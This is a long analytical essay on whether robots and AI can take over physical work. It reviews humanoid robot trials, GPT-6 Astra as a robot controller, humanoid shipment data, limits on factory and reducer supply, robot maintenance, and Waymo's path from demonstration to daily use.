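The last column matches a video in which Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. Figure gave no error rate and did not disclose how many attempts the video took, as The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, about half of all attempts would complete all 61.

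The second row applies when the robot notices each failure, the failure does no lasting damage, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Then one retry at each step raises success over 20 steps from 36% to 95%, a larger gain than improving each step from 95% to 99% without retries. A robot that can recover from mistakes therefore does not need to be nearly perfect. It can try again after dropping a towel but not after breaking a glass, and many mistakes in a chip factory would also be irreversible.

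### What robots managed in 2026

Figure ran the largest recent test of whether robots can cope with unfamiliar places. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay and sent in robots running Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. The robots had never been in these homes, and Figure collected no training data there. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, gives the results for each task. A trial failed if the robot ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

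| Task | Required for success | Successful trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | Pillows and quilt in place, bed covered | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

Figure also tested an otherwise identical model that had not been trained on Index. It succeeded in about 9% of trials, or 8% in Fox's account. The evaluators worked blind, and no test task made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The comparison is good evidence that recordings of people can improve a robot, but weaker evidence of general skill. Figure had trained the robot on all three tasks in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new, and 极客公园's reporter thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit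 show flats.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, objected that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and that Figure's robot failed almost half the time. Sunday's system had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because Figure's test required four towels in a row. If each towel was equally likely to go wrong, Figure's 62% success rate over four towels implies about 89% per towel. That would mean Figure's robot failed on about 11% of items and Sunday's on less than 1%, but the comparison is rough because the items and settings also differed.

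Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data while holding the model's size and the task data constant. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement, and the error at eight units was almost exactly what the first three results predicted. However, this trend is in prediction error, and the published results do not show how many doublings would raise the share of tasks completed from 56% to 99%.

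Rivière and Denain reviewed earlier results from many companies in February 2026. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and jeans with 75%. They averaged about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock, most of which required less than nine hours of task-specific data. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them, and another of the company's robots laced shoes at about a quarter of human speed. Nobody had shown a robot connecting cables inside a cramped computer case, which is closer to real repair work.

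The review identifies transfer to new objects and places as the main obstacle, ahead of speed. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) makes the same judgement about the field. The company's robots have tidied homes that were not in their training data and folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But most demonstrations that Rivière and Denain examined used a robot trained for one task in one setting.

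### A general-purpose model at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its skill with robots surprised roboticists. Earlier language models could break a job into steps, but they needed a second model to produce the movements. Astra can specify the gripper positions itself. According to Williams, it briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. This benchmark, introduced in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares general-purpose robot controllers in simulation and on real robots.

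*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra also outperformed conventional control software on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. It succeeded in 90% of trials of an object-selection task, against 30% for the conventional software, and cost about $5 per attempt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the model worked on single and paired arms, dexterous hands and a humanoid, but that its success depended heavily on the task. The paper also found that the usual limits on the number of steps understated the model's ability.

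These results count against premise 3, at least in its simple form. Astra beat systems trained to control robots, although OpenAI did not build it for that purpose. Williams links its skill to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also shows in the 3D models it makes of houses and car transmissions. Anthropic found a similar trend across its own models. On a set of robot tests scored from 0 to 1, Opus 4 reached 0.115 and the later Mythos Preview reached 0.389. But none of the leading models Anthropic tested could control a humanoid without a separately trained movement controller.

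Astra's greatest weakness is speed. The Chinese robotics company Galbot measured it in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). Making a simulated humanoid walk for 30 seconds took 250 queries to the model at about 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulation stood still during each wait, but a real humanoid would have fallen over long before the first answer arrived.

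Engineers can get around part of this by having the large model plan and a small, fast model control the robot's movements. When Galbot's researchers combined Astra with π0.5 in this way, the pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. The small model still has to learn its movements from robot data, so this reduces the data shortage but doesn't eliminate it.

### The argument from touch

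Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. People learn dexterity through touch, and robots lack the touch sensing to learn it in the same way. A video of someone threading a needle shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or when the thread began to slip. If the skill is largely a matter of reacting to such sensations, robots will not learn it from more video. Goldberg shares some of Brooks's wider worries about the field, according to The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025).

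Astra's failures fit this argument well, since it can recognise objects and find its way to them, and it fails mostly when the outcome depends on contact. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that in one set of trials Astra put a block into a bowl 19 times out of 20, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. Xu Huazhe, the founder of a Chinese robotics company, found that Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but could not push something with it, stack boxes or fold clothes, according to *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026). In Galbot's tests with robot hands, the model also had trouble coordinating several fingers on one object.

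But slowness could also explain these failures. A person who could look at a puzzle piece only once every 40 seconds would also have trouble fitting it. And robots have done some delicate contact work with little or no sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robot turned keys in locks without force sensing, although it was about five times slower than a person. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability, but this is a single task in a controlled factory.

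Manufacturers can also add touch sensors. The fingertips of Figure's current robot detect forces as small as three grams, and Helix 02 used touch together with cameras in the palms to pick out individual pills. Such sensors address Brooks's complaint about the hardware, but they do not provide the years of experience with touch that a person brings to a new task. Recordings of people collected through an app probably contain little of that experience, so robots would have to build up most of it themselves, at the speed of physical work.

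### Whether better AI would be enough

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) that robot control will come with general intelligence, because an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already take spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and some remote jobs require control in real time. He thinks an AI that had mastered all of them would lack only the machinery.

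Binder cites teleoperation as evidence that existing machinery is good enough for skilled work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, built undersea structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and performed surgery through robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, a cable-operated device with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work through such a device, the device is not what prevents a robot from doing it.

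This shows that robot hardware can do skilled work without a sense of touch. But Brooks's argument is about how dexterity is learned. A surgeon at a console has handled objects since infancy and can guess from the sight of stretching tissue how hard the instrument is pulling. Teleoperation shows that someone who already has a sense of touch can work without using it. It doesn't show whether an AI could learn the skill without ever having had a sense of touch.

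Binder's premise also assumes a great deal. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could run a robot almost by definition. Premise 3 concerns the period before AI can do every remote job. During that period, an AI might outperform people at AI research, which is largely writing code and running experiments, but still be too slow or clumsy to operate a crane.

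Cotra addresses this period, expecting automated AI research to lead to AI that learns from orders of magnitude less data. Planned Obsolescence lists mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacturing among the skills such AI would learn. On this view, the data shortage comes from current learning methods. People prove that better methods are possible, since they learn to fold a towel in far less than 100,000 years. If a new method needed a thousandth of the data, Goldberg's 100,000 years would shrink to 100, and 100 robots working around the clock could gather that in a year.

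There are early signs that AI can learn a new robot task from a video or a few demonstrations. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, filmed a person doing a new task and gave the video to GPT-6 Astra, and the robot arm then did the task on the first attempt, according to 机器之心. The RoboICL method gives Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of the robot's recent actions, without further training. It led on several benchmarks, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (2026). One filmed success proves little, and learning a task from a video is easier when the model already knows how to grasp. Learning a contact skill that the model lacks would be a harder test.

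Cotra's prediction also depends on AI systems being able to invent better learning methods. The models in Epoch AI's test failed when asked to invent a training method. If AI systems learn to do this, premise 3 could stop holding within a few years, even if it holds today. The timing would depend mostly on the speed of the software loop.

Experiments could settle much of the disagreement with Brooks. Researchers could give a skilled human operator and an AI the same robot and cameras, without touch feedback, and ask both to fit plugs, turn screws and replace worn parts. If the operator succeeded where the AI failed, the robot would be good enough and the AI would lack the skill. If the operator also failed, but succeeded with touch feedback, the hardware would need work, and Binder's inference from teleoperation would not extend to those tasks.

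A second experiment would test how robots learn the skill. Figure compared two models that differed only in whether they had trained on Index. A company could run a similar comparison for touch by training one model on images alone and another on images and fingertip forces, then doubling the data several times. If Brooks is right, the model without touch would stop improving at contact tasks well before it was reliable enough to be useful. To test Cotra's claim, researchers could count how many demonstrations each new generation of AI needs before it can do an unfamiliar contact task 99 times out of 100. A fall from thousands to about ten would mean that the data gap was closing even if nobody collected more data.

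## Robots at work and how fast more could be built

Most robots that do paid work in 2026 need very little of the skill that AI companies are trying to teach robots. Factories had about five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The typical machine is an arm bolted to the floor that repeats a movement an engineer programmed, on parts that always arrive in the same place. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. At that rate of growth, annual installations would double about every nine years.

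Warehouse robots, which mostly carry goods, make up a second large group. Companies bought 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than the year before, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Sales of full-size humanoids (those taller than 140 centimetres) came to only about 7,000. The federation said that most humanoids did specialised jobs, often steered remotely by a person, and that high maintenance costs and a weak business case were holding back sales.

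Humanoids are still the robots most relevant to the argument from physical work. Even with more of today's robot arms and carts, a person would still have to set out the parts, as in Lee's description of industry. A mobile robot with hands might be able to do that job.

### Who buys humanoids

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Three Chinese companies, Agibot, Unitree and UBTECH, accounted for three-fourths of the third-quarter shipments.

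Few of these machines replace a worker. Counterpoint Research (2026) divided the 22,000 or so humanoids of the first half of the year by use:

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guiding visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

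Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. The third quarter did not change this much, because most of its growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). UBTECH shipped about 3,200 humanoids in the third quarter, up from about 1,000 in the whole first half, helped by a new series designed to interact with visitors. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said that factory and warehouse projects were still mostly experimental and that wider use should come in the first half of 2027, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

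A rival count in TechNode (2026) puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70% of first-half shipments. The two counts may sort the same robots differently, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers is arguably in commercial use. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also lists different estimates of total shipments for the first half of 2026, which are 19,100, 22,000 and more than 30,000, the last from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

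The counts agree much better on growth. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so they doubled about every six months. But demand for humanoids for display and research does not show that they are useful workers, and it could run out well before demand for labour would. Some purchases help indirectly, because robots in shops and in data centres for robot training supply experience that AI companies lack.

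Zhan Kun, who runs Agibot's supply chain, said in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that finding commercially viable uses was a greater obstacle than manufacturing capacity, though chip supply was also a problem. Agibot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and six months to build the next 10,000. It expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply that it had shipped about 14,000 by the end of September.

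### Planned fleets and new factories

GXO, a large and experienced warehouse operator, and the robot maker Apptronik announced one of the larger plans for humanoid labour in November 2026. From 2027 they will test Apptronik's Apollo robot at picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes in working warehouses. If the trials meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Manufacturers worldwide shipped about 1,000 humanoids every six days in the third quarter.

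Tesla, by contrast, built the factory first. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla still gave investors no count of the Optimus humanoids it had made, and that Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made". By October the company had begun what Musk called early production in Fremont, California. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla had installed most of a line designed to make one million robots a year, and that Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Tesla plans to ship robots to customers in 2027, at first for industrial work. But in 2025 Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids at most, according to an estimate from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026).

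UBTECH opened a humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a site of about 14,000 square metres that should make more than 10,000 robots a year, some on legs and some on wheels. Automated stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners into each robot, which then runs for over four hours of joint, walking and lifting tests. UBTECH plans to complete a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift per working day. Running around the clock, the line could in principle make about 50,000 a year. So far UBTECH has shown the ten-minute pace only in simulation and during start-up, and it still has to find buyers for the robots.

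### Hours, speed and failures

Humanoid robots have now worked in a few workplaces long enough to leave a record. The best-known case is BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's second-generation robot loaded sheet-metal parts. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that during the eleven-month project the robot ran for over 1,250 hours, in ten-hour weekday shifts, and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

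Those 1,250 hours amount to about 25 weeks of work at one station, at three parts per car and one car every two and a half minutes. humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports an 84-second cycle, which would have been fast enough for that line, and more than 99% accuracy in placing parts. At exactly 99%, the robot would have misplaced about 900 parts, or one about every 80 minutes. But Assembly Magazine points out that Figure did not publish data on how well the robots met their performance goals, so these numbers may be targets rather than results.

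Agility Robotics reports much more running time, with over 65,000 hours for its Digit robot at nine customer sites. That is about 32 years of full-time work for one person. The total does not show how much Digit moved in that time or how often someone had to help it.

Agibot and the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi have published success rates. Agibot's G2 robots loaded tablets into test equipment and unloaded them at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang. IIoT World reports a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds, 310 tablets an hour and a success rate above 99.9%. The hourly figure is too high for one robot handling one tablet per cycle, so it probably covers more than one robot or more than one tablet per cycle. In June, eight of the robots worked around the clock for several days. Two Xiaomi robots fitted nuts on a car assembly line for three hours, with a 76-second cycle and a 90.2% success rate, according to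 New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*.

| Robot | Task | Time on record | Success rate | Time between failed attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot G2 | Loading tablets into testers | 140 hours continuously | Over 99.9% | At least 3 hours |
| Xiaomi humanoid | Fitting nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% | 13 minutes |

A failed attempt matters more if a person has to deal with it. Live in the Future, a website that discusses the economics of humanoids, assumes one task a minute and two minutes of human work per failure. On those assumptions, a robot with 90% success fails six times an hour and takes up 12 minutes of someone's time. One person could therefore look after as many as five such robots, although the website concludes that each needs a dedicated person to watch it. At 99% success the number rises to 50, and at 99.9% to 500. These ratios hold only if each robot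 detects its own failures and calls for help. Otherwise someone has to watch it all the time, whatever its success rate.

The most useful figures are hard to find. According to Live in the Future, most makers publish no reliability data. Figure described its hardware failures at BMW as "minimal" without giving a number, and China Daily's account of the Longcheer run omits both the number of human interventions and the time a person takes at the same station. A customer cannot work out what an hour of robot labour costs without knowing how often the robot breaks down, so GXO was sensible to make its order depend on trials.

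### Production today and in wartime

Suppose that these problems went away and a robot could do most manual work. Denain and Rivière, in their April 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, ask how quickly factories could then supply such robots. They start from output in 2025 and its trend since 2022:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
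| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

If every trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière do not believe this number, because growth is easy from a base of a few hundred machines and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Quadrupeds are a more reliable guide. Companies use them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut the price of a basic model to about $1,600.

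A robot that could replace a worker would cause a surge in demand, so the analysis turns to cases in which war caused one. It compares how much output grew per year before and after the shock:

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
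| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière find that the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable. Quadruped output already grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The same kind of shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5, and cut the doubling time from ten months to between five and eight. Output of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

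The result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Synthetic rubber production grew much faster than the range, though it started from almost nothing, and drone production grew more slowly. A machine that could do most manual work would be worth far more than a tank, so companies might try harder to increase production. But wartime governments could order car factories to make aeroplanes, and a robot company cannot.

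### Building the factories

New robots need new factories, and a company can put up a factory building faster than it can get the production line working. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time in China at six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. For most Western countries, they put it at two years or more. American companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

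To estimate the floor space, they use RoboFab, the Oregon factory where Agility makes Digit. It covers 70,000 square feet and makes perhaps 150 to 500 robots a year, with a target of 10,000. They assume 6,000 a year is realistic, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for cars. UBTECH's plan for Liuzhou gives about 0.07, so the estimate looks reasonable, even though neither factory has reached its target.

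Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would require 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. The estimate for running the plants may be too low, because RoboFab is meant to employ 500 people, and the same number per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's ratio gives a figure above their range, but expect large factories to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 workers would be a small part of the world's manufacturing workforce, so a shortage of workers would probably not stop the expansion, though companies would need time to train them.

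### The reducer ceiling

Most parts of a robot are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are the scarcest part relative to need.

An electric motor works best when it spins fast, but at high speed it produces little torque, or turning force. A robot's shoulder needs to turn slowly and lift a heavy arm, so a set of gears called a reducer sits between the motor and the joint to reduce speed and increase torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly 100 times the torque. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) lists typical ratios of 50 to 160 for arms and 5 to 10 for legs, where a low ratio lets the joint give way a little and absorb the shock of each step.

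The gears also have to fit together very closely. If a shoulder joint has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can be off by more than a millimetre, which is enough to miss a connector.

Humanoids use three main kinds of reducer. Planetary gearboxes, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave gears, which work by bending a thin metal ring, fit into tight spaces such as wrists and fingers. Dividing the world's yearly output of each kind by the number in one robot gives a ceiling on humanoid production:

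| Reducer | Made per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | About 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers limits present factories to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. The practical limit is lower, because this figure assumes that humanoid makers buy every suitable reducer in the world and leave none for industrial arms and other machines.

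Humanoid makers shipped robots at a pace of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter, so shipments could grow eightfold, or double three more times, before reaching the ceiling. If they kept doubling every six or seven months, they would reach it in the first half of 2028. At its full rate of a million robots a year, Tesla's line alone would need twice as many of the scarce reducers as the ceiling allows, unless Optimus uses fewer of them than Epoch's reference robot. Optimus may well use more reducers overall. Denain and Rivière report about 50 actuators in each of its hands and estimate that such designs could triple the number needed per robot.

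The limit can rise, however. Unlike chip makers, who work in nanometres, reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres and do not need clean rooms. On present expansion plans, reducer output should at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think 10 to 30 times today's output is plausible if demand surges.

Other shortages would appear soon afterwards. Present supplies of torque sensors and of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle, would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids. There are enough planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for 1.5 million, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. A company that wanted to make five million humanoids a year would therefore have to expand the supply of all these parts at the same time. Denain and Rivière think the true supplies may be larger, since much of the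 output is missing from public data.

### What could happen by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the factory and parts limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. The table gives the annual production rate the world could reach by the end of 2030.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder | Needs unusually good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
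| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The wartime comparisons alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. The table's figures are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of rapid production.

Market forecasts, which do not assume a leap in ability, are lower still. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts about 510,000 humanoid shipments a year by 2030. Whether shipments reach half a million or ten million depends mainly on what the robots can do. If they remain mostly guides and performers, production will not surge and the limit set by reducer supply will hardly matter.

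Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. They leave out robots that build other robots and very capable AI that directs the work, both of which would shorten the later stages. Their estimate is useful for testing premise 4 because it shows roughly how fast physical industry could expand with people still in charge.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain the present AI population. A robot that ran around the clock at human speed could cover about four full-time jobs, so factories making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would add the equivalent of 20 to 40 million workers each year. If AI learned to do the work, a shortage of robots might then delay the takeover of AI production until several years after the surge began, but probably not for decades. This estimate is generous in assuming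 that the robots keep working.

### Wear and repair

Shipments count every robot once, including those that break. The number still working depends on how long they last, and the effect of a short life depends on how fast production is growing. Let P be the current yearly output, L the life of a robot in years and g the continuous growth rate. After a long period of steady growth, the working stock is

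(P/g) × (1 − e^(−gL))

With constant production it is simply P × L. For an output of five million a year, the results are:

| Life of a robot | Working stock if output doubles every year | Working stock if output is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 million | 5 million |
| 2 years | 5.4 million | 10 million |
| 5 years | 7.0 million | 25 million |
| 10 years | 7.2 million | 50 million |

In a boom, most robots are new, so a fleet of robots that last two years is only a quarter smaller than a fleet of robots that last ten. Poor durability would do little to stop an early expansion. Once growth slowed, the fleet of two-year robots would be 80% smaller, and most new robots would replace worn-out ones. Industrial arms are far past that early stage and are still durable. The federation's figures imply that factories retired only about 4% of their robots in 2025.

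Repairs take labour as well as money. If each robot broke down once per 100 hours of work and a technician needed four hours to fix it, a fleet of 10 million robots working a single shift would need about 400,000 technicians, several times the factory staff in Epoch's main estimate. With one breakdown per 1,000 hours, it would need about 40,000. Both rates are hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth because the makers have not published theirs.

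The limited evidence suggests that the delicate parts fail first. At BMW, the forearm was the most common source of hardware failures in Figure's robot, because it has to fit several joints into a small space and get rid of their heat. A humanoid also needs most of its skill in its arms and hands. Replacing them is expensive. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

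Spare parts would also come from the same supply as parts for new robots. If a fleet of one million humanoids needed one new planetary reducer per robot each year, repairs would use one million reducers, which is a third of today's world output and enough for about 170,000 new robots. Replacing a reducer means opening a crowded joint, disconnecting cables and fitting parts together precisely, which is close to the contact work that robots still do badly. Until robots can do these repairs reliably, a larger fleet will need more human technicians.

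## What self-driving cars show about moving from demonstration to daily use

Self-driving cars are a better guide than humanoid robots to how long it takes to get from a good demonstration to daily use. Humanoid robots have only a short record of paid work, while engineers have spent more than twenty years trying to make AI drive in places that weren't set up for it, among people who never agreed to take part in a test.

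### From desert races to paid rides

In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered $1 million to the winner of a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and in 2007 six completed a race through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

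Google started its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Brin's prediction was therefore about three years too early for Phoenix and much further off for most people. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road in 2020, but Tesla still does not have that many.

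### Why the last failures take so long to remove

In the debate with Cotra, Lee offered an explanation for the missed forecasts. About ten years ago, he said, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly and observers thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but the time needed to get there turned out to be very hard to predict.

A system that handles 99% of situations correctly fails once in 100, while one that handles 99.99% fails once in 10,000. Suppose a car meets one situation per mile that could go wrong. A fleet driving four million miles a week would fail 40,000 times a week at 99% and 400 times at 99.99%. The rarer failures are also harder to study, because an engineer with one test car might see a failure every day at 99% but wait months for one at 99.99%.

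Checking the improvement also takes longer. If a system fails at a rate r per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without failing is about e^(−rN). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, the car must drive about 3/r miles without failing, because at that distance the chance falls to 5%. Each tenfold improvement in reliability therefore takes ten times as much driving to confirm.

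Safety is hardest to demonstrate for deaths because human drivers cause so few per mile. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) put the distance needed to show that self-driving cars match the human death rate at 275 million miles without a fatal crash. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously, according to GlobalSpec. The table applies the same formula to less serious crashes, using the human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the cities where it operates. The last column assumes a fleet that drives four million miles a week, about as far as Waymo's does.

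| Event | Rate for human drivers | Distance needed without one | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million miles | Under 2 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles | Under 4 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 16 months |

A single fatal crash along the way would raise the last distance to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, a major software change also restarts the count, since different software drove the earlier miles.

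Kalra (2017) told a committee of the US Congress, in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, that test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to cover such distances. Yet the cars needed experience on real roads to become safe, much as teenage drivers do, and gaining it exposed other people to some of the risk. She suggested letting companies deploy a small number of vehicles first and raising the limit once those had proved safe. Waymo's expansion roughly followed this pattern. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in its taxi service. That is almost RAND's distance, but it does not establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers, because RAND's distance applies only if there are no fatal crashes, and Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries.

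### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

The evidence on injuries is now strong. In its own analysis, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes over those 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for human drivers. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo counted 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the human rate, and they made up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still had.

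Waymo chose the comparison, and some of its choices affect the result. For example, it raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. But the independent IIHS study, which covered an earlier 50 million driverless miles, found almost the same result, with 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found 68% fewer crashes overall among those serious enough to report to the police. This figure varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

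Neither average reflected the problem that caused Waymo the most trouble in 2026. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

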